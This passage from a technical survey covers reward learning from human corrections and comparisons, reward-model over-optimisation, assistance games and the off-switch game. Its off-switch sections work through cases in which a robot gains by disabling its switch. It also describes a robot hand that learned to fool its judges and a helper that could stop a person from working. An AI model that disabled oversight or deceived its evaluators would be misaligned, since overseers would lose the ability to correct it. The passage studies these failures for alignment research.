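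It would not automatically make them careful around lava. In large problems, a neural network estimates both the value of an action and how uncertain that value is, and Bajgar and colleagues warn that it learns to do this only where it has data. They recommend adding recordings of other behaviour in the same environment to the expert's demonstrations. If none of these recordings included lava, the network might assign a high value to crossing it, with very little uncertainty.

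## A robot arm that detects a missing term in its reward

The robot in the red lava example could not tell that its hypothesis space lacked the intended reward. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for a robot to detect this. The paper's robot is a jointed arm that carries cups to a table, and people correct it by pushing it as it moves.

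### Reading a push as evidence

The arm's reward is minus a weighted sum of features:

R(path) = −(θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …)

Each Φ is one reward feature, such as the cup's height above the table, summed over every step of the path. The weight θ determines how heavily the robot penalises that feature.

A push moves the arm only for a moment, but the robot assumes that the person wants the rest of the path to change too. It bends its planned path smoothly in the direction of the push and updates the weights:

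new θ = θ − α × (Φ of the bent path − Φ of the planned path)

where α is the step size. If someone pushes the cup down, the height total falls, the penalty for height rises, and the robot plans a lower path.

Suppose the robot can learn only the weight on height, and the current weight of 0.5 is already right. The robot carries coffee over a laptop, so its owner pushes the arm sideways. Her push also lowers the arm slightly, and the height total falls by 2. With α = 0.1, the weight rises to 0.7. The robot now carries the cup too low and has learned nothing about the laptop.

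Bobu and colleagues saw this happen when a person tried to keep a cup upright and the robot's only feature was distance to the table. The robot kept changing the weight on distance, and its path oscillated.

### Measuring how well the features explain a push

The update assumes that people tend to choose pushes that improve the path and take little effort. As in inverse reward design, β measures how reliably people do this, and when β is zero, their choices are random. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it. A low estimate means none of the rewards the robot can represent explains the push well.

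To get the estimate, the robot calculates how much the push changed its features, then finds the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount:

β = k / [2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)]

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ is the penalty for effort. Suppose pushes have two dimensions, λ is 1, and only the downward part of a push affects height. If the owner pushes 1 unit down and 0.5 sideways, β is 2/[2(1.25 − 1)] = 4. If she pushes 1 unit down and 4 sideways, β is 2/[2(17 − 1)], or about 0.06, because most of her effort changed nothing that the robot can represent.

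The robot then has to decide which values of β count as low. Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people correcting a known aspect of the path, and calculated β with and without that feature in the robot's model. The robot uses these examples to estimate the probability q that its features explain a new push, and multiplies the usual change in the weights by q. If q is 0.05 for the sideways push, the weight for height rises from 0.5 to 0.51 instead of 0.7.

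Another 12 people compared this method with the ordinary update. They corrected either the cup's height or its tilt, and the robot had the relevant feature in half of the tasks. The main measure was regret, the difference between the feature totals of the robot's path and those of the desired path. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret, and participants reported less unintended learning. The two methods did about equally well when the robot had the feature.

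### Teaching the missing feature

Ignoring the push protects the weights that were right, but the robot still carries coffee over the laptop. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) address this by having the robot ask the person for feature traces when β falls below a threshold. In each trace, she guides the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. For the laptop, she starts with the cup above it and moves the cup away until she is comfortable with the distance.

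A neural network learns the feature, φ, from the order of the states in each trace. For a state s that comes before a state s′, it should give a high value to

P(s above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

The training also encourages all the traces to start at similar values, near 1, and end at similar values, near 0. A trace with 39 states, the average in the experiments, contains 741 ordered pairs, so ten traces provide about 7,400.

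The robot then adds the feature to its reward with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain. It updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which is normally the new one.

Suppose the robot chooses only how far from the laptop to carry the cup. It has a fixed penalty for detours, and it has learned from the traces a feature that falls linearly from 1 at the laptop to 0 at 30 centimetres away. The owner's push moved six points on the path from 0 to 20 centimetres away, so the feature's total fell from 6 to 2. With α = 0.1, the feature's weight rises from 0 to 0.4. The weight for height stays at 0.5.

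| Distance from the laptop | 0 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned feature | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Detour penalty per point | 0 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Total penalty with a weight of 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Before the repair, the robot minimised the detour penalty by going straight over the laptop. The total penalty is now lowest at 20 centimetres, and the feature moves with the laptop.

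The traces give the order of the states but not the spacing between their values. For these four distances, the values 1, 1, 0, 0 fit the ordered pairs slightly better than the even slope in the table does (a loss of 2.64 compared with 2.76). A smooth slope therefore has to come from the network or from additional traces.

### How well feature traces work

Bobu and colleagues taught a real arm six features, including distance from the table, keeping the cup upright, and distance from a person. They compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many of them far from the traces. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely matched the true ones. The hardest feature, which penalised hitting two objects or passing between them, had only roughly the right shape.

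They then tested whole rewards in three tasks, each with one missing feature. The baseline was deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learns the reward directly from demonstrations. It also received the known features, and its demonstrations contained more states than the traces. The rewards learned with feature traces had a lower mean squared error at every amount of data and produced better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. The baseline did not consistently improve with more demonstrations.

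In a user study, 12 people taught three features to a simulated arm, using ten traces per feature. Their features had much smaller errors than untrained networks and were not significantly worse than an expert's, though a study this small could miss a real difference. Rewards built on these features were more accurate than the baseline's, even though the baseline learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

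These tests simplified the problem. All the participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Because the network had trouble learning from positions and orientations together, the researchers also gave it only the kind of data relevant to each feature, which a robot could not select without knowing what it was missing.

Bobu and colleagues expect abstract features, such as comfort, to be harder for people to teach. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method so that a person can teach every feature separately before the robot learns any reward.

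### A missing feature or a clumsy push

Suppose the owner had wanted to push the cup down, but her hand slipped and she pushed 4 units sideways. The robot would calculate the same β of 0.06 as when she was protecting the laptop. If it ignores the push, it misses one correction, which she can repeat. If it asks for feature traces, it wastes her time and could learn a feature that nobody wants.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. For example, 12 people demonstrated how to keep a cup close to the table. The robot had the right feature, and it calculated that the best path dropped to the table immediately. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor fit. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot identified the right feature.

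A good fit can also be misleading. When people moved the cup away from their bodies, some of their paths also avoided the laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the person, so from one such path it inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. This kind of mistake becomes more likely as the hypothesis space grows, because some reward will fit almost any single push. More varied corrections would help, since a wrong reward is unlikely to fit all of them.

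Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, estimate a separate β for each feature. In their model, the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁ + β₂θ₂Φ₂ + …)

where θ is now the reward for a feature instead of the penalty. Each β appears only as a multiple of its θ. If the product is zero, the person may not care about the feature (θ = 0) or may not have paid attention to it (β = 0), and the demonstrations can't show which. The robot therefore looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names them to the person, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, this led to more accurate rewards than asking at random.

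This robot chooses its questions from a list of candidate features it already has. So does the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a follow-up on how to resolve the uncertainty once the robot has found it. Neither robot could ask about the laptop if the laptop weren't on its list, whereas Innes and Lascarides' agent could ask what else the reward depends on.

### Whether to obey an order the robot can't explain

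The arm learns little from a push it can't explain, but it also has to decide whether to do what the person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can follow it or choose another action. The robot learns the reward's weights from these orders, whereas in the off-switch game its uncertainty about the reward is taken as given.

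If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot has the right features, it eventually earns more than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues simulated what happens when it has the wrong ones:

| Robot's features | Obedience | Reward compared with always obeying |
|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Lower than it should be | Can be worse |
| Some irrelevant extras | Higher than with the right features | Better, and eventually as good as possible |

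A small example shows why missing features make the robot disobey. Suppose the robot knows only two features, and three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the two weights have a positive sum, and the first is best if the sum is negative. The middle action is never the single best choice, so the robot treats an order to take it as a mistake. But the middle action might be the only one that protects the laptop. With a third feature for protecting the laptop, the robot could explain the order and would have a reason to follow it.

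Milli and colleagues use this pattern to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that were the only order it had ever received. A robot with the right features should almost always pass this check, so if it often fails, it treats this as a sign that features are missing and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

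This advice is compatible with the arm's caution, because obeying a correction and learning from it are separate decisions. The arm could move away from the laptop now without changing its weights.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should risk including too many features rather than too few. That is good advice for a robot that receives many orders, as theirs did, but a household robot may get only a few corrections. In that case, extra features give the robot more ways to misread the corrections and can hide the fact that another feature is missing.

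### Asking a language model for the feature

Recent methods use a language model to identify the missing feature. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) give the model a person's demonstration and the robot's best path, and ask which feature explains the difference. The model also writes code to calculate that feature. The robot then refits its reward weights and repeats the process if its path still differs from the demonstration.

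The researchers scored the resulting paths from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best, in tests where the goal or an important object had moved. The method scored at least 0.99 in small grid worlds and between 0.53 and 0.93 on a simulated arm. Asking the language model for all the features at once, without comparing paths, gave 0.77 to 0.90 in the grid worlds and 0.45 to 0.59 on the arm. According to the paper, its method did better on every feature, but a language model that chose both the features and the weights did equally well at keeping the cup away from a person. The robot also used the true features to decide when to stop, which it could not do in a home.

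*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets the person explain the problem in words. If the person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the language model can add a feature for the laptop, generalise it to all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature for a bowl. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. Saying what is wrong is much less ambiguous than a clumsy push.

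The paper compares this method with three others in grid worlds. Each column shows the score when the robot's features needed a particular kind of edit:

| Method | Add | Generalise | Remove | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' method, which only adds | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Long list of features, which the model shortens | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Language model rewrites the list in one step | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
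| Separate steps to add, generalise and remove | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

On a simulated arm, the new method learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it through a series of five corrections. The other methods got worse as they collected irrelevant features, which shows that such features are a risk when data are scarce. In a study with 12 people, participants rated the new method significantly higher than Peng and colleagues' on task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended effects. As in the earlier studies, the researchers told participants which preference to teach.

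Related methods use language models for only one of these edits. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with instructions about what the robot should focus on, and needs up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier language-based methods. *GIFT* (2026) infers the intent behind demonstrations so that a learned reward also applies to new objects, and it improved results with more than 50 such objects. But the inferred intent can be too broad or too narrow, and the robot has no calibrated measure of its uncertainty.

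All these methods depend on the language model's knowledge of what people usually care about. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* acknowledges that its method fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. The method also ignores how strongly someone feels, so it would use "stay even further away from the laptop" to identify which feature matters but not to set that feature's weight. Someone who wanted the arm to avoid an apparently empty part of the table might do better to teach it with feature traces, which don't require a language model to make sense of the preference.

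## Learning the reward from a person: comparisons and assistance games

Someone who can't name or demonstrate what a robot is missing may still be able to say which of two results is better. Designers have two main ways to use such judgements. They can fit a reward function to the judgements and let the agent optimise it as if it were the true reward. Or they can build a helper that stays uncertain about the reward while it works and treats whatever the person does as evidence about it.

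### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted rewards to people's choices for simulated robots and video games. A person couldn't reward these agents directly, because they need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice and someone would have to watch all of it. Instead, people watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict a reward for every step. If its predictions for two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

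e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives a total of 3 to a clip of the parcel robot going round a wet tile and 1 to a clip of it crossing the tile. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is then e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. If 75 out of 100 people prefer it, training reduces the gap between the totals from 2 towards ln 3, or about 1.1, where the predicted probability is 0.75. Adding the same number to both totals doesn't change the predicted probability, so comparisons leave some of the ambiguity that affects rewards inferred from behaviour.

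People also make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. This changes the 0.88 to 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.05 = 0.84 and caps the predicted probability of any answer at 0.95, so a single mistake can't distort the reward model much.

Three processes run at the same time. The agent practises with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using the predicted rewards. The program picks pairs of clips from this practice and shows them to a person. The reward model learns from the person's answers, which changes the rewards the agent receives.

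With 700 comparisons, this method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks. People took three to five seconds per comparison, so 700 took less than an hour. In one task, people's answers worked better than answers generated from the true reward, apparently because the instructions told them to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The agents also learned behaviors for which nobody had written a reward function. After 900 comparisons, a one-legged robot could do backflips and land on its foot each time.

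The results were less even on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. The agent improved a great deal on most games but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single run.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score. It kept up endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had learned only from the agent's clumsy early play, so its predictions were wrong for the skilled play that came later.

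### Optimising a learned reward too hard

The Pong agent is an example of over-optimisation, in which the score from the reward model keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Measuring this with human judges would take an enormous number of answers, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used its choices between pairs of replies to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised a language model against these smaller models.

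They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. In both cases, Gao and colleagues measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the original one. Their measure, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. The gain in true reward followed these formulas:

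- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The values of α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α determines how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how soon it turns down. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n:

| Distance d | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true reward | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0 |

With best-of-n, the gain peaks at a distance of α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

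Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the agent could optimise them further before the true reward fell. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger did not worsen over-optimisation. Designers often add a penalty for moving away from the original policy, but in these experiments it only had the same effect as stopping training early.

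Noise in the reward model explains part of the pattern, but not why the true reward falls. Suppose half the variation in the model's scores is random error. A reply that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better. The agent gains less than the scores predict, but a higher score still means a better reply. Gao and colleagues suspect that the true reward falls because the agent moves into situations that were missing from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length at which people would prefer a short one.

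Fresh comparisons should therefore help, as they did in Pong. Under the formula for reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run that moves a distance of 7.4 gains nothing. Four runs that each cover a quarter of this distance, with a new reward model each time, gain about 5.1 in total. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

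Some later methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

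### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the divergence from the original policy, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

If the replies are random draws from a normal distribution, the best of 775 will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and comparing them in every possible pair takes about 300,000 comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons are enough to rank about 2,450 replies, but the best of those will be only about 3.5 standard deviations above average. Each further improvement needs many times more comparisons. Doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion.

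Aouad and colleagues tested this using a model with 70 billion parameters to supply the true reward and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n could reach. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99% of the variation and a straight line in M explained 57%, but log M without the square root fit just as well as the formula. The square root gave a clearly better fit only for the two larger reward models.

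The practical advice is to let K grow with log M, because a tighter limit wastes some of the data and a looser one risks over-optimisation. The experiments used no human judges and did not train a policy. The theory assumes that the reward for one reply gives no information about the reward for another, whereas a reward model is meant to generalise from some replies to others.

### Using the reward model's own uncertainty

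If the trouble comes from unfamiliar replies, a reward model that recognised them could warn the agent. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies this idea to best-of-n sampling by choosing the reply with the highest value of

predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets the degree of caution. Suppose one reply has a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 3, and another has 4 and 0.5. With λ = 1, the adjusted scores are 2 and 3.5, so the program picks the second reply.

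The hard part is estimating the uncertainty. The usual approach is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 to decide which clips to show people, though on some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random. *PIRA* (2025) describes such ensembles as giving only "partial robustness" against over-optimisation, and many uncertainty-based methods as hard to apply. The models in an ensemble may also all make the same mistake, as with the plant-watering robot's networks.

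Ensembles also need a lot of computation when each member is a large language model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) instead trains one reward model to predict a range for each reward, and uses the width of the range to steady the training of the policy. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this way of training language models.)

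It isn't yet clear which of these estimates to trust. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several methods and found that the best one depended on the case. The comparison deliberately left out policy training, so a method that did well might still fail to prevent over-optimisation. In their review of the field, Aouad and colleagues describe limiting how far the policy can move as the consensus remedy.

### A game in which only the person knows the reward

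All these methods try to make a fixed reward model safer to optimise. In an assistance game, the helper has no fixed reward model. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game for two players, a person and a robot, with these parts:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
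- a set of possible reward parameters θ, such as how much the person likes coffee
- a reward R that depends on the state, both actions and θ
- a starting distribution over states and reward parameters, and a discount factor

At the start, θ is drawn at random, and only the person sees it. On each step, the person and the robot both see the state, act, and see each other's action. Both aim to maximise the total of R. The robot therefore doesn't copy the person's goals. If its owner likes coffee in the morning, it does best by making coffee for her, not by getting some for itself.

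Because the players share a reward, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, though nobody programs either behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a game about office supplies. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49, and the robot at first considers every division of value between paperclips and staples equally likely.

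If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth only 1.00, but the robot can infer that she likes both about equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own output and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, so it does not allow for this choice.

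One can find the best pair of policies by turning the game into a partially observable MDP whose hidden state includes θ. A game with 64 states and ten possible reward functions becomes an MDP with 640 hidden states. The robot needs to remember only the current state and the probability it assigns to each possible θ. Solving this MDP is far easier than solving a general cooperative game with private information, but it is still hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes general planning of this kind as too slow for a robot to do while it works, and gives an exact solution for problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty.

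In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the person and the helper learn their policies over T rounds. Their total shortfall, measured against about 63% of the best possible reward, grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this bound on the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the two agree on a simple code beforehand.

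Christiano and colleagues describe learning from comparisons as a special case of this game, in which the person can act only by stating preferences. In practice, the agent then treats the fitted reward as known, so it no longer has a reason to check with the person before acting.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest example of such a reason. A robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. Being off is worth 0.

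Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +4 to the person with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average, so it is better than switching off, which is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the action is good, she will allow it when it is worth +4 and press the switch when it is worth −5. Waiting for her decision is then worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average. The robot gains 2.0 by leaving the switch alone, because the person stops it exactly when the action would do harm.

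Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any belief. If the person never makes a mistake, waiting is at least as good as the robot's other choices, and strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

A person who makes mistakes is less useful. If she misjudges a fraction e of both good and bad actions, waiting is worth 2.4(1 − e) − 2e, or 2.4 − 4.4e:

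| How often the person errs | 0% | 10% | 30% | 45% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of waiting | 2.40 | 1.96 | 1.08 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Value of acting at once | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Waiting stops being worthwhile when she errs a little over 45% of the time. At 50%, her decision is unrelated to whether the action is good, so the robot is switched off at random half the time and does better to disable the switch.

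If the robot's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

σ² × (how strongly the person's decision responds to the value) − |μ| × (how often she overrules the robot)

The first term grows as the robot becomes more uncertain and as the person's judgement improves. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is confident that it should keep driving safely and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

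A designer could try to make the robot defer more by programming it to be less certain than the evidence warrants. The robot would then be less useful, because it would ask about actions it should simply take, or propose the wrong action. This loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### AssistanceZero: helping to build a house without seeing the plan

Most assistance games solved by 2025 had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, created one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and a helper build a house together in the block-building game Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan of the house. They work in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high, with ten types of block (including air), which gives the helper over 20,000 possible actions. The reward is 1 for each step that brings the building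 closer to the plan, such as placing a correct block, and −1 for each step that takes it further away.

The helper can't talk, so it has to infer the plan from what the person does. Some jobs require little information. For example, the helper can dig the foundation of a house once the person has marked the outline, but decorations are much harder to guess.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained a helper with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it stopped placing them. The reward also depended on the person's actions, which made it hard to learn which of the helper's actions were useful. Rewarding the helper only for its own blocks worked slightly better, but this was no longer an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that it could also be dangerous, because the helper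 could earn more reward by stopping the person from working so that it could place the blocks itself.

Their own algorithm separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero knows the rules and the aim of the game, so it can work out where each sequence leads. A helper knows neither what the person will do next nor which blocks are correct. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that remembers the game so far and makes four predictions:

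- which actions look promising for the helper
- how much reward will follow from the current situation
- which type of block the plan has at each position
- what the person will do next

To evaluate an action, the program repeatedly simulates what might follow. It samples the person's next move from the network's prediction and averages the reward over the possible plans. If the network gives a 70% chance that a brick belongs in an empty position and a 30% chance that the position should stay empty, placing the brick has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. After each round of practice, the network learns to predict the actions the search chose, the rewards that followed, the true plan and the person's actual moves.

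The first tests used a simulated person, which had learned by imitating real players, and houses that the helpers had not seen in training:

| Helper | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with the best modifications | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well when it chose actions directly from the network without searching. The search had therefore mattered during training, and the advantage didn't come from extra computation during the test.

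Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with helpers trained the way companies train language models. One learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict what people would do next, and acted only when it was confident, much like a code-completion program. Another received further training on recordings of an expert human helper. The researchers tested them with a more realistic simulated person, who needed 245 actions when working alone. These helpers saved only four or five of those actions, while AssistanceZero saved 66.

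Sixteen real people then built a house under four conditions, in random order:

| Helper | Average rating for helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Trained on recordings of an expert | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than in the fourth condition, where they worked alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

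The study has no helper trained on human comparisons, so it does not directly compare this section's two designs. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that such training would be hard to apply here because more than half of a helper's actions are movements, and a judge could hardly say whether a step to the left was better than a step up. But Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips instead of single actions, and similar comparisons might have been possible in Minecraft.

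The helper also started with a lot of knowledge. It trained on houses that people had built and could check its guesses against the true plans during training. Its designers knew the exact form of the reward and left out only the plan. For most household tasks, nobody has a list of possible goals to draw training examples from.

### A helper with nothing left to learn

A robot in the off-switch game defers because it is uncertain, so it has less and less reason to defer as it learns. The website Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. With the same two possible values, +4 and −5, the figures change as follows:

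| Probability that the action is good | Gain from asking a perfect judge | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.00 | 45% |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.2% |

One reply is that a good assistant should behave this way. A robot that knows exactly what its owner wants gains nothing from her corrections. Even if the robot is only 99% sure, asking a fallible person would make things worse on average, provided the robot's probabilities are accurate.

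The reply fails if the robot's confidence is misplaced. The earlier robots with a missing feature became sure of the wrong reward because the right one was not among those they considered. Suppose such a robot is 99% sure that an action is good when it is worth −5. A careful owner who errs only 2% of the time would almost certainly stop it, but the robot calculates that asking her isn't worthwhile, so she can't rely on the switch when she needs it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, and conclude that designers must represent its uncertainty accurately. That is difficult when the robot's model leaves out something the designers haven't thought of.

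They also acknowledge that, in their game, the person is the only source of information. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, run a test that shows whether the action is good, and then decide. This would be worth 2.4, while waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 1.96. The robot would still be uncertain when it disabled the switch, so uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that it will keep the switch enabled.

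### A wrong model of the person

An assistance game requires a model of how people behave, and the helper will misread them if the model is wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight models, two of which assumed that people choose nearly the best actions for building a house. People simulated with these two models finished about 80% of the house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Helpers trained with these two models did worst when paired with the other models.

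Models that only imitated real players predicted individual actions well, but small errors accumulated and they built too slowly, finishing only 8% to 10% in three minutes. The best helpers came from models in which the simulated person searched for good actions but stayed close to what real players tended to do. These models finished about 26% in the same time. All the data came from 18 games by five people, so a useful model didn't need much data in this case.

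That result is encouraging, but people building a house from a visible plan are unusually easy to model because they know what they want and nearly everything they do is a step towards it. Learning from comparisons also relies on a model of the person, made up of the Bradley–Terry formula and the assumption that 10% of answers are random. This model is simpler, and a person comparing two clips has fewer ways to behave unexpectedly than one doing a task.

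### What the person can't see

The person may also lack information. Suppose a robot has found a leak behind a wall and proposes to cut the wall open. Repairing the leak is worth +4, but the owner can't see it and would press the switch. Waiting is then worth 0, so the robot does better to start cutting, even though the owner's decision is reasonable given what she knows. If the robot can show her the leak, it again has a reason to wait. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) is about off-switch games in which the players may not see everything.

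An agent trained on human comparisons may learn to look successful without doing the task. Gao and colleagues describe a robot hand trained on human feedback that only appeared to grasp a ball. The judges rewarded what they saw, so a larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind would only have trained it to fool them more reliably.

Sometimes the learner has the incomplete view. A chatbot, for example, sees what a user types but not what the user believes or is trying to do. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a learner that estimates such hidden facts with an imperfect model. They prove an upper bound on the error in the learned reward. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but another part comes from the imperfect model and remains however many comparisons people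 make.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that an assistance game removes the incentive to deceive, because the helper's reward depends on what the person wants and not on their feedback. In Minecraft, the computer could check each block against the plan. For language models, they suggest writing a large set of task descriptions and having one model play the user. Another model, which can read the description, would judge whether the assistant has completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low reward from the judge. But the judge would be a learned approximation of what people want, and training an assistant too hard on its verdicts could cause the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

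## Games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

The Minecraft helper had to guess which house its partner wanted, but its designers had given it the general aim of completing a house. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover the aim as well. The ARC Prize Foundation released this collection of puzzle games in March 2026 to measure how efficiently AI systems learn something new. Nobody tells the player what the controls do, what the shapes on the screen are, or how to win.

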